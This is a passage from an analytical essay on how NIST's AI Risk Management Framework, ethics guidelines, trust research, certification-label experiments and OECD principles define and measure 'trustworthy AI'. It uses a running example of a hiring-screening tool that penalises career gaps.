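| Valid and reliable | The system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps doing so without failure | ISO 9000 for validity; ISO/IEC TS 5723 for reliability, accuracy and robustness |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | ISO/IEC TS 5723 |
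| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully | ISO/IEC TS 5723, adapted, for resilience; NIST for security |
| Accountable and transparent | Information about the system and its outputs is available to people who interact with it | NIST for transparency; no definition of accountability |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means | NIST |
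| Privacy-enhanced | Norms and practices protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity | NIST's privacy framework |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Somebody has addressed harmful bias and discrimination | NIST |

NIST's diagram shows validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics because NIST considers them necessary for trustworthiness. Hiring accountants by lottery, for example, would treat parents returning to work the same as other applicants, but it would be a poor way to find good ones. Accountability and transparency appear in a vertical box beside the others because they relate to all of them. NIST notes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but that an opaque system is hard to check for either problem.

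The base is sound only if the requirements the system has to meet are sound. NIST borrows a definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". Nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so the vendor has to use something else as the truth, most likely the employer's past hiring decisions. If earlier recruiters turned away people with career gaps, a tool that did the same would count as accurate. NIST suggests that accuracy results may be split by group, but this would not expose the problem, because the tool could match the old decisions equally well for people with and without gaps.

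The fairness characteristic has to cover this, and NIST's account of bias is good enough to do so. NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias, none of which requires anyone to be prejudiced. Systemic bias is present in an organisation's practices and the wider society, as when hiring records reflect decades of reluctance to employ mothers. Statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, and the vendor's data may include very few people who returned to work after a long break. Human-cognitive bias concerns how people use the output. For example, a recruiter may assume that anyone below the cut-off is a weak candidate. NIST adds that a system can still be unfair after its harmful biases are reduced, for instance if disabled people cannot use it.

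According to NIST, transparency answers the question of what happened, explainability how it happened, and interpretability why. If the applicant asked about her rejection, transparency would let her learn that the tool gave her 41 points and that nobody read applications below 60. Explainability would let her learn how the tool reaches a score, for example that it gives weight to continuous employment. Interpretability would let her understand that her own score was low because she lost the points she needed for spending five years out of paid work.

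NIST writes that explaining AI systems rests on the assumption that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of the output. That may be true of a doctor puzzled by a diagnosis, but it fits the applicant badly, because a clear explanation would give her better grounds for worry.

The definition of transparency does seem to include her, because it covers people who interact with a system without being aware of it. But it asks only that information be available, so the employer would not have to tell her that the tool exists, though the AI Act will require this. NIST also advises organisations to consider what transparency costs them and whether they need to protect proprietary information. A vendor could use either reason to refuse her request.

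### Who is part of the system

NIST calls all seven characteristics "socio-technical system attributes". If a socio-technical system includes the people, organisations and rules around a technology, this is close to the European expert group's definition, which required everyone involved to be trustworthy.

NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) suggests a narrower reading. It calls AI systems socio-technical because they are "influenced by societal dynamics and human behavior", but people can influence a system without being part of it. NIST also defines an AI system as "an engineered or machine-based system" that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions. On this reading, the tool is what has to be trustworthy, and the employer's behaviour matters because it affects the tool.

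The expert group would call the whole arrangement untrustworthy if the employer set a reckless cut-off, while NIST treats the cut-off as part of the "context of use" in which somebody assesses the tool. A careful assessor would look at the cut-off under either definition. Under NIST's, however, the finding would be that the tool is unfair in this setting, which leaves out the employer that chose the cut-off.

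NIST also calls trustworthiness "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum", but does not explain what "social" means. The nearby sentences suggest that people have to decide what counts as trustworthy enough. NIST wants human judgement to determine which metrics to use and where to set the thresholds, and it says trustworthy systems often have to meet criteria that "interested parties" value. The employer and the applicant are both interested parties, however, and they would probably choose different thresholds. If "social" meant that trustworthiness exists only between people, which was Metzinger's objection to the whole idea of trustworthy AI, a list of characteristics of trustworthy AI systems would make no sense.

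The definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723 have little social content. Reliability is an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure" over a set period and under set conditions, and the item need not be an AI system. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances. An engineer could test the screening tool against either definition without knowing who bought it or whose applications it scores.

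These definitions are consistent with the claim that trustworthiness is social, because somebody has to decide what "as required" means. But that decision comes before the test and is easy to overlook afterwards. If the employer required a tool that cuts the recruiters' reading by 80%, and the tool does so every week, it performs as required.

NIST's own comments are broader than the definitions it borrows. It says that safe operation depends partly on responsible decisions by deployers and end users, and that a robust system should also limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. Still, the borrowed definitions cover performance, safety and resilience, which engineers already know how to test. NIST warns that standards of fairness are hard to define and differ between cultures. It says that trustworthy AI depends on accountability but does not define the term.

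### What the four functions involve

The framework's fifth chapter, *AI RMF Core* (NIST, 2023), describes four functions. NIST divides each into categories and then into numbered outcomes. Organisations may choose among these categories and outcomes according to their resources, and NIST says they are not a checklist. Govern, which covers policies, roles and culture, supports the other three functions.

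An organisation usually begins applying the framework to a particular system with the map function. The employer would write down what the tool is for, what business value it has, whom it could affect, and how likely and how serious each effect is. NIST recommends consulting people outside the team that built or deployed the system, possibly including those it affects. After mapping, the organisation decides whether to go ahead. Mapping is the best chance for somebody to notice that career gaps are far more common among mothers, and to ask how the tool treats those gaps.

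NIST acknowledges that each company may have a limited view of the risks at this stage. The vendor often will not know how customers plan to use its tool, so it may have tested the scores without considering that an employer might ignore everyone below a cut-off. The vendor does not have to tell the employer how it measured risk, so the employer may not know. Both companies could map risks carefully and still miss a harm caused by combining the scores with the cut-off.

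The measure function covers testing before deployment and regularly afterwards. Its wording is stricter for some characteristics than for others. The system must be "demonstrated to be valid and reliable", and demonstrated to be safe. For fairness, the organisation only has to evaluate the system and document the results, and for privacy, transparency and accountability it only has to examine and document the risks. An employer that found the tool gave mothers lower scores, and recorded this accurately, would have achieved the measure function's fairness outcome.

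Whether the organisation then acted on the risks it had found would depend on the manage function, in which it decides how to respond to them. After deployment, it should have a plan for monitoring the system that includes ways to collect input from users, appeal against and override the system's output, and shut the system down. It should also tell affected communities about incidents and errors. These outcomes could help the applicant most, since an appeal might lead a recruiter to read her application for the first time.

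### Duties inside the organisation

Govern contains 19 outcomes. Most describe a state of affairs, such as policies being in place or responsibilities being clear, without specifying who should bring it about. One names the organisation's executive leadership, which "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" in developing and deploying AI. An appendix assigns governance and oversight to management, senior leadership and the board of directors. Elsewhere, NIST recommends that the organisation keep the people who check a model separate from those who build it, and define who oversees the AI and in what role.

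This could work well when applied to the employer. The board would approve the use of screening software, a named executive would be responsible for it, someone who had not helped build or install it would test it, and recruiters would know when they may override a score. A company that achieved NIST's outcomes would have a documented answer to the question of who is accountable if things go wrong, which the European expert group had dropped.

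However, the forum, in Mark Bovens's sense, would be inside the company, because the recruiters answer to an executive and the executive answers to the board. NIST describes those at the top as concerned with "the impact and sustainability of the organization as a whole". A board may demand a full account of a faulty tool when it threatens the company with lawsuits, but it has less reason to do so when the tool saves money and the people it harms do not complain.

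The framework gives outsiders little power over the employer. The applicant could not easily find out whether the employer follows it, because it does not require a public declaration. The employer should have a procedure to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate" feedback from outside the team, but if she wrote to complain, the employer would decide what priority her letter gets. The provision for consulting affected communities is weaker still, since the organisation consults them only as its own tolerance for risk makes necessary. If the employer ignored all of this, she could not appeal to NIST, which does not handle complaints or certify anyone against the framework.

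NIST also spreads responsibility widely, calling the decision about whether AI is an appropriate tool for a purpose "the joint responsibility of all AI actors". The framework's appendix lists affected individuals as additional AI actors, so on a literal reading the applicant shares responsibility for the decision to use a tool she has never heard of. NIST cannot have intended that, because elsewhere it treats affected people as a separate audience who inform those doing the work. But if the applicant asks whether the vendor or the employer made the mistake, each could cite joint responsibility in good faith.

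A voluntary framework may still help outsiders indirectly. An employer could write it into its contract with the vendor, which would give the employer a claim if the vendor did not comply. A company that publicly says it follows the framework has made a commitment in Katherine Hawley's sense, so people can distrust it if it breaks its word. Courts and regulators may also start to treat a NIST document as the measure of reasonable care. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring predicts that a related draft, the Cyber AI Profile, could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators and plaintiffs. That prediction concerns cybersecurity, where NIST's guidance has a long history, and it may not carry over to hiring.

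If it did, the documentation would be the most important thing the framework asks for. A written finding that the tool gave mothers lower scores would be strong evidence in a discrimination case. Fear of such a case might lead the employer to fix the tool, or its lawyers might advise it not to run the test.

Banking offers an example of an outside check. The OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, has a framework that bank examiners use to evaluate how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. A bank that screened loan applicants with software could therefore have to explain its controls to an outside examiner. NIST's framework does not provide for such an examiner, and NIST concedes that using the framework will not by itself create the right accountability mechanisms or incentives.

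### Trade-offs and risk tolerance

NIST accepts that its characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. It notes that making a system easier to interpret may reduce privacy, and that a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which affects decisions about fairness.

All three could come up in the hiring case. The vendor might choose between a simple scoring rule that recruiters can explain and an opaque model that picks slightly better employees. The opaque model would mostly benefit the employer, while most of the loss would fall on applicants who want an explanation. Or the vendor might delete family details from its data to protect people's privacy, but then it couldn't check how the tool treats parents.

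NIST does not say how to settle such conflicts. It says that analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but that the choice depends on "the values at play in the relevant context". Organisations should make that choice transparently and be able to justify it, though NIST does not specify to whom.

NIST's advice to balance the characteristics is in some tension with its claim that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. If that claim is right, extra accuracy cannot make up for poor fairness, and an organisation should put its effort into whichever characteristic is weakest. Balancing suggests instead that a loss in one characteristic can be worth a gain in another. NIST also says that some characteristics matter more than others in a given setting and that they rarely all apply. An employer could use this to avoid improving its hiring system's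 weakest characteristic, by deciding that the characteristic is not very relevant to hiring.

The framework gives organisations even more discretion over how much risk to accept. It "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. Organisations should follow any laws or industry rules that set a limit, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves. The one firm limit is that if a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment should stop until somebody can manage those risks.

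The definition of tolerance works for a company deciding how much of its own money to risk. In the screening case, the employer sets the tolerance and pursues the objective, but the applicant bears most of the risk. NIST acknowledges that the risk remaining after precautions falls directly on end users and affected people, and says that documenting it will inform end users. This is little use to the applicant, who is not the end user and may never see the documentation. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt criticised the EU's proposal for leaving judgements about acceptable risk mostly to developers. Their criticism applies more strongly to NIST's framework, under which no authority can overrule those judgements.

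Because the framework covers every industry, there is good reason for limits to differ by use. An error rate that is acceptable in film recommendations would be reckless in a hospital. NIST encourages organisations to write "profiles" that adapt the framework to a particular use, such as hiring. But the need for different limits does not explain why the organisation that benefits from a use should set its limit. NIST's roadmap for the framework lists guidance on trade-offs and on reasonable risk tolerances among its top priorities, so NIST evidently regards both as unfinished.

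It is also unclear how much the framework achieves. NIST expects better risk management to improve trustworthiness and "in turn, cultivate public trust". This is a claim about people's attitudes, which NIST's separate 2021 draft on user trust approached through psychology. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves measuring "bottom-line improvements" in trustworthiness to future work and encourages organisations to evaluate their own progress. Until someone measures these improvements, wide use of the framework shows that organisations find it convenient or reassuring, but not that their systems deserve more trust.

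### The revision and the newer drafts

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directs NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The instruction appears under a heading about protecting free speech and American values. NIST says on its main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, that a revision is under way, but it had not published a draft by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains current.

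The clearest target is the third category under the govern function, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risks and calls for diverse teams to inform decisions. NIST argues for such teams on practical grounds, saying that people with different backgrounds are more likely to voice different assumptions and notice problems. Someone who had returned to work after raising children might well have asked about career gaps. Removing the category would make that question less likely to come up, although asking applicants directly would be a more reliable way to raise it.

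The instruction does not mention bias or discrimination, so NIST could keep fairness as a characteristic, along with the outcome that calls for testing it. How much of the current text on fairness NIST keeps will depend on how broadly it reads the instruction, since that text refers to "equality and equity".

The administration kept the economic argument for trust. The Action Plan attributes the slow adoption of AI partly to "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology" and partly to a lack of clear standards for governance and reducing risk. It also calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. The European expert group, too, hoped trust would increase the use of AI, but it worried more about whether the technology would deserve that trust.

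The word "trustworthy" also remains in use. On 7 April 2026 NIST announced a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Sheh and Stanley (2026) write in *Concept Note* that adopting AI in these settings "relies on AI systems being worthy of trust". Most of their examples are systems with specific technical features: AI agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested guardrails, monitoring systems that resist manipulated input, and robots with redundant safety systems. A few also involve human supervisors.

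The note treats trustworthiness as a property of the system, but the profile would work through relations between organisations. It is meant to help infrastructure operators choose risk management practices and then tell developers and suppliers what they require, in terms those companies can act on. This has a good chance of working, because an electricity company that buys unreliable software may black out its own network and so has strong reason to demand evidence. The employer in the hiring case has less reason, since it loses one good candidate out of many when it wrongly rejects someone.

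Another draft could make evidence available outside the companies involved. *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*, from the digital policy site CADE, reports that NIST has drafted templates for public documents describing AI datasets and models. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and plans to submit a revised version to a standards organisation as the basis for a voluntary standard. If vendors used the same template, and it covered such results, a journalist or campaign group could compare their hiring tools and see which vendors had tested for career gaps. But the templates describe data and models, so a document about a tool would probably not mention a cut-off that the employer chose later.

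Since 29 September 2026, federal agencies have also been under orders to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the legal definition of AI has not changed, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*.

### If both companies followed the framework

In NIST's framework, "trustworthy" describes AI systems. Under one outcome, organisations should retire old systems without reducing their own trustworthiness, but NIST does not list the characteristics of a trustworthy organisation.

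The framework's duties fall on organisations, and within them on executives, boards and the teams that build, test and use AI. Organisations take on these duties voluntarily, so a vendor or an employer could drop them.

The evidence would be mainly the two companies' own tests and documents. NIST calls for assessors who are independent of the company or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Neither company would have to publish the assessors' findings.

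If the tool failed, the employer's executives would answer to its board. The applicant could appeal if the employer had chosen to create an appeals process, but the employer would decide the appeal itself. To hold either company accountable to anyone outside it, she would need discrimination law, which applies whether or not the companies use the framework.

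## Whether trustworthy systems win trust

The European expert group hoped that ethical AI would win users' trust and so spread more widely, and NIST expects good risk management to increase public trust. Both assume that when developers make better systems, people will see that they are better, trust them for that reason, and so use them. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, write that maintaining trust may be critical for the adoption of AI, but that people may use a service they don't fully trust if they feel they have no alternative.

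In the screening case, the chain could break at any point. The employer might not notice that one vendor's tool is fairer than another's. An applicant might hear that the tool is fair and still not trust it. Applicants who distrust the tool may apply anyway, and the employer may keep using it.

### Trust in a hundred guidelines

Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, studied how AI ethics guidelines use the two words. She combined the documents from five earlier overviews with some they had missed. After removing duplicates, she had roughly 100, from companies, public bodies and research institutions. She wanted to see what each text meant by trustworthiness, so she didn't start with a definition. The collection leans towards texts in English, and it lacks some documents that were no longer online. She cites documents for each pattern she describes but mostly doesn't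 count them, so her uses of "most" and "rarely" are matters of judgement.

The guidelines differ on who should do the trusting. Some refer to the general public. Those from companies and business associations tend to emphasise customers, clients and users, and those on health care also mention doctors. Citizens and employees appear only occasionally. A guideline focused on customers' trust would direct a hiring software vendor's attention to the employer, not the rejected applicant.

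The guidelines also differ on who or what people should trust. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 refer to trust among AI researchers and developers. Other texts call for trust in developers and designers, or in the technology itself. Reinhardt complains that the guidelines group together trust between people, trust in institutions and trust in technology without establishing how much each matters.

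Their accounts of what makes AI trustworthy are broader still. Many mention transparency, and others add safety, privacy, human oversight, audits or the avoidance of harm. A few include inclusive growth and women's economic empowerment. No principle appears in all of them. Reinhardt concludes that "trustworthy" has become an umbrella term for everything people consider good. She calls this an intellectual "land of plenty", a mythical place where everything is available at once and nothing conflicts.

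This matters because the principles conflict, and few of the guidelines explain which should take priority. A developer can then pick whichever principle suits it. If asked about fairness, the vendor could truthfully reply that its tool is trustworthy because it encrypts everyone's data. Some questions a wary person might ask rarely come up, such as who built the system, who paid for it and what data it learned from.

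Reinhardt's other main criticism is that the guidelines conflate trust with trustworthiness. They describe trust as something to build, foster or elevate, as if the party that wants to be trusted could produce it alone, and they seldom mention that people can withdraw it. She objects that people also have to grant trust, and they may refuse to trust a trustworthy system or trust an untrustworthy one because it has a pleasant voice. She finds the same mistake in a research paper proposing that users perceive AI as trustworthy when it is lawful, robust and ethical, which may be true but would need to be tested.

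A company that makes its system trustworthy to sell more of it may therefore be disappointed. Reinhardt concludes only that the company may need a better reason to keep trying than winning trust, or a different incentive, such as binding standards. She also thinks that respecting people's autonomy means accepting their decision not to trust. On that view, a vendor should not use marketing to win over an applicant who dislikes automated screening.

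### Whether researchers have done better

Researchers define technical qualities more carefully than the guidelines do, but many of them also use "trustworthiness" loosely. For *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two academic conferences on the ethics of AI, for the word "trustworthiness". They screened 235 papers and kept 43 for review. They excluded literature reviews and papers that called for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling trustworthiness.

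The reviewers found significant progress in defining attributes such as transparency and robustness, but they think the research too often neglects social and ethical questions in pursuit of technical precision. They call trustworthiness a contested concept, shaped by whoever has the power to define it. They also note that some scholars use the word for a quality of the trusted party and others for the truster's perception of that quality. Reinhardt found a similar confusion in the guidelines. The papers were also hard to classify. When three of the reviewers independently coded a quarter of them, their agreement averaged 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

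A second review, *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023), examined 172 papers that discussed trust in some detail to see how they connected it to particular ethical principles. Of these, 108 discussed trust in connection with transparency and explainability, 23 with accountability, and only eight with contestability, meaning people's ability to challenge a decision. Many of the papers assumed that explanations build trust. Where they had evidence, it was mixed, and transparency sometimes reduced trust. Most did not check whether users could fully understand the explanations.

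Reduced trust is not always a failure. If a clear explanation showed the applicant that the tool had deducted points for her career gap, she would rightly trust the tool less.

### NIST's formula for a user's trust

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a draft NIST report, tried to model users' trust in AI. It starts from the premise that meeting technical requirements does not guarantee that a system will be widely adopted, because the user decides whether to trust it. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023, the month it published its risk management framework, but says the project laid the foundation for its later research on measuring user trust.

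The draft expresses the trust that a user *u* has in a system *s* in a context *a* as a number between 0 and 1:

```
T(u,s,a)   = UTP(u) * PST(u,s,a)
PST(u,s,a) = UX * PTT
PTT        = sum of p_c * s_c over the nine characteristics c
p_c        = q_c / (sum of all nine q ratings)
s_c        = m_c / r_a
```

User trust potential (UTP) is the user's general readiness to trust AI, which may depend on personality, culture, age and experience. Perceived system trustworthiness (PST) is how trustworthy the system seems to that user. It combines the quality of the user's experience with the system (UX) and the system's perceived technical trustworthiness (PTT).

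The last of these depends on nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. For each one, the user judges how much it matters here (its pertinence, *p*) and whether the system has enough of it (its sufficiency, *s*). Pertinence is the user's rating, *q*, from 1 to 10, divided by the sum of all nine ratings, so that the pertinence values add up to 1. Sufficiency is the characteristic's measured value, *m*, divided by the risk the user perceives, *r*, also rated from 1 to 10.

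Stanton and Jensen give two examples, a doctor using a diagnostic system at risk 10 and a student using a music recommender at risk 2. They calculate only accuracy's contribution to PTT, but the totals can be calculated from their figures. The diagnostic system scores at least 75% on every characteristic except accountability, where it scores zero, giving it a PTT of about 0.07. The music recommender scores zero on objectivity, accountability and privacy and 2% on explainability, giving it a PTT of about 0.29.

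The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose a careful vendor sells a fair tool that explains its scores, and a careless vendor sells a tool that gives parents lower scores. An applicant assesses the fair tool and a recruiter assesses the biased one. Both consider only accuracy, objectivity and explainability. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Applicant and fair tool | Recruiter and biased tool |
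|---|---|---|
| Weight of accuracy, objectivity, explainability | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Measured value of each | 90%, 95%, 80% | 80%, 30%, 20% |
| Weighted average | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Perceived risk | 8 | 2 |
| PTT (average divided by risk) | 0.11 | 0.345 |
| UX | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| UTP | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Trust, T | about 0.03 | about 0.28 |

The biased tool gets about ten times as much trust. The recruiter cares mainly about accuracy, likes the interface and has little to lose, while the applicant could lose a job. If the careful vendor redesigned its application form and doubled the UX score, the applicant's trust would also double, although the tool would be no fairer.

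Because the formula divides by risk, a flawless system could not score above 0.1 at risk 10, even with a perfect interface and a completely trusting user. People do trust surgeons and pilots with their lives, so dividing by risk can't be right as it stands. Stanton and Jensen present the formula as an illustration, without data to support it, and they list how to rate risk among the open questions. It is still useful for showing that a system's quality is only one influence on trust, since a vendor could also raise trust by persuading people that little is at stake.

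It is also unclear whose trust the formula should measure. In its comment *NIST FLI Response to Trust and AI* (2022), the non-profit Future of Life Institute objects that the formula handles intermediaries badly. A doctor may trust a diagnostic system while the patient distrusts the doctor. In hiring, the recruiter's trust affects whether the employer keeps the tool, while the applicant's has very little effect.

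Stanton and Jensen also report a benefit of distrust. In a well-known experiment, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to work out the rule behind them. Most guess "add two" and test only sequences that fit the guess, so they never discover that any increasing sequence would do. People primed to feel distrust were more likely to try sequences that broke the rule they had guessed. Similarly, a recruiter who distrusted the screening tool might read a few applications below the cut-off and notice the career gaps.

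### Warranted trust

People can trust a trustworthy system for the wrong reasons. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) calls an AI model trustworthy with respect to a "contract" if the model can keep to it. The contract, an idea taken partly from Katherine Hawley, is whatever people expect of the model, such as accuracy or equal treatment. Someone's trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

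They give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the user may often be right. But if someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it just as much. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even when the model is good and never fails.

Researchers can therefore test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. The more their trust rises or falls with the system's quality, the more of it was warranted. The employer's recruiters would probably fail this test because they never see the applications the tool wrongly rejects, so they would not notice if it wrongly rejected twice as many.

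Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, argue that users can judge a system's trustworthiness only through cues, such as explanations, performance figures or the look of a page. People with little time or expertise tend to assess these cues by rules of thumb. In a survey of 2,500 people that the paper cites, respondents judging websites mentioned design more often than any other cue. Dishonest companies can easily copy a design, so Liao and Sundar recommend cues that are expensive to produce.

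An outside audit is a cue of that kind. Jacovi and Miller argue that an expert's opinion can give a non-expert warranted trust, provided that only a system capable of keeping the contract could pass the evaluation. The applicant's trust in the screening tool could be warranted without her understanding the audit, as long as the auditor would have failed a tool that penalised career gaps. If the auditor passed every vendor that paid, her trust would be unwarranted.

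### Trust in the people behind the system

Most of this work treats trust as a relation between one person and one machine. Duenser and Douglas think that people often trust or distrust those responsible for an AI system rather than the system itself. They describe a "duality of trust", in which someone relies on the technology and trusts its supplier. A person can do one without the other, for example by using a product she finds dependable while disliking the company that makes it.

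People may also trust a new AI tool they know nothing about because they trust the brand or an earlier product. An applicant who admires the employer's furniture may assume that it chose its hiring software carefully. She may be right, but a reputation for making good furniture is poor evidence about hiring software.

On Jacovi and Miller's definition, a person trusts a model to fulfil a contract. Duenser and Douglas worry that this obscures the developer. The criticism is only partly fair, because Jacovi and Miller chose the word "contract" to imply that the developer has an obligation. But their test changes only the model, so it would not detect an employer that set a reckless cut-off for a sound tool. Duenser and Douglas point out that people affected by a system depend on its user and provider as well as on the AI, and may distrust a system that its users consider trustworthy.

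### Experiments with certification labels

If most people cannot read an audit, they might learn its result from a label. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt doubted that an expert's certificate would create much trust, and researchers have since tested the idea.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census for age and gender. They used an existing Swiss label for digital services, which an organisation receives after auditors check 35 criteria. Each survey participant chose one high-stakes scenario (medical diagnosis, hiring or a loan) and one low-stakes scenario, such as music recommendations. They were asked "how much would you trust the AI in the scenario presented?", a question about the system rather than the company using it. They answered on a scale from 0 to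 100, learned about the label, then answered again assuming the AI had received it.

With a certification label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. So people trusted a certified system with a diagnosis, a job or a loan less than an uncertified one with something minor. The study's design may explain some of the increase, because it had no control group that answered twice without seeing a label, and participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find.

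The interviews show that a label may communicate little. Only two of the 12 interviewees thought the definition of "fair user interaction", one of the label's four categories, covered what they had expected. Some also worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system, but did increase it among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits Scharowski and colleagues' suggestion that a label shifts the question from whether to trust the AI to whether to trust the certifier. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses another possible explanation, that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and less well for those that are already clearly good or bad.

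The largest effects come from three experiments about a tool much like the one in the screening case. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that uses "MyJob", an AI system that decides who gets an interview. Only some participants saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of what it meant. All of them then used a seven-point scale to rate statements measuring cognitive trust (a judgement of competence) and affective trust (a more emotional kind that includes belief in the system's good will).

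In the first experiment, with 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages, the label raised both kinds of trust by a little under one point. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised cognitive trust by about two points, and a label that listed the European expert group's seven requirements raised it by 2.6. The third experiment used a sample of 846 people representative of the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. The label with the seven requirements raised trust by roughly 0.8 to 1 point, with about the same effect for a hiring tool as for a music recommender.

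These results are good evidence that a label can make people say they trust an AI system more, but weaker evidence for the rest of the chain. In the third experiment, participants who saw no label read that the system "has not received a certification label", so part of the gap may be a penalty for lacking one. Elsewhere in their data, De Almeida and colleagues did find that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. A small vendor with a fair tool could therefore lose trust because it can't afford certification.

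In the experiments, people's intention to use such systems also rose with trust. But an applicant doesn't choose the employer's software, so her intention to use it mostly means that she would still apply. The label raised the average score for the statements about affective trust, which included "MyJob cares about my well-being," so it may have encouraged people to credit software with feelings it doesn't have.

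The most serious limitation is that MyJob does not exist, so participants who read that a panel of experts had checked it could not find out whether the experts were right. They would have trusted a biased tool just as much if it had carried the same label. By Jacovi and Miller's test, such experiments cannot show whether the trust was warranted. To find out, researchers would need to have a certifier assess several real hiring tools, some known to be biased, and then test whether people trusted the better ones more. The expert check in the experiments is also stronger than what EU law requires, because vendors of hiring software will assess their own products.

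*The impact of labeling automotive AI* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) tested the word "trustworthy" without a certificate. The experiment randomly assigned 478 people to read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then asked them about driving assistance. The two groups differed on only two of 13 measures. Those who read about trustworthy AI expected the technology to be easier to use and rated it as more benevolent. With 13 comparisons, one of those differences could easily be due to chance.

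The word made no difference to how much people blamed the AI when something went wrong. Blame ratings averaged about 3.5 out of 5 in both groups. If this result holds for other kinds of AI, Mark Ryan's proposal to write "reliable" instead of "trustworthy" would do little to stop people from blaming the AI.

### What the surveys measure

A 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that about two-thirds used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen while use grew. Trust may still affect use, since people might use AI even more if they trusted it, but the survey shows that AI can spread quickly without it.

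The 46% figure concerns AI systems, not the companies that make them or the bodies that regulate them. The Pew Research Center asked about regulators in a separate 2025 survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 55% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively. The medians were 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

Someone who distrusts the products may want a strong regulator for that reason, so she could consistently give a low answer to the first survey and a high one to the second. Neither answer shows that her trust is well placed. When Pew asked about the EU, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect, so respondents could not judge the EU by how it enforced them.

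## OECD principles and ISO standards

Two sets of voluntary international texts focus on the organisations that build and use AI, although both use the word "trustworthy". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, wrote principles for governments and businesses. ISO and IEC, the standards bodies whose vocabulary NIST used for several definitions, created a scheme under which companies can be certified for how they manage AI.

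### Responsible stewardship

Ministers from the member countries adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May, six weeks after the European expert group presented its guidelines. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the following month G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it, but courts cannot enforce that commitment.

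The first half of the Recommendation contains five principles for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The OECD defines neither part of the phrase. A steward normally looks after something on behalf of others, so the OECD seems to be asking for both AI that is trustworthy and people who take care of it responsibly.

The OECD's definitions mostly concern the people involved. "AI actors" are those who play an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, from planning and data collection through testing and use to retirement. The vendor of the screening tool and the employer are both AI actors. The rejected applicant is only a "stakeholder", a wider group that includes everyone AI systems affect, directly or indirectly. This distinction is clearer than in NIST's framework, which counts affected people among the AI actors.

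Only one of the OECD's five principles, on robustness, security and safety, is worded mainly as a requirement for AI systems. The principles on human rights, transparency and accountability place requirements on AI actors, and the one on inclusive growth and well-being addresses stakeholders in general. These principles would be harder for a vendor to treat as product features than the European expert group's requirements. To follow the transparency principle, somebody has to make the applicant aware that she is dealing with AI and give her information that would let her challenge her score. The OECD also wants a plain explanation of the data and factors behind the score, but only "where feasible and useful".

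The OECD assigns duties to organisations but attributes trustworthiness to their AI products. In the preamble, it calls the trustworthiness of AI systems a key factor in their adoption and hopes to turn "AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

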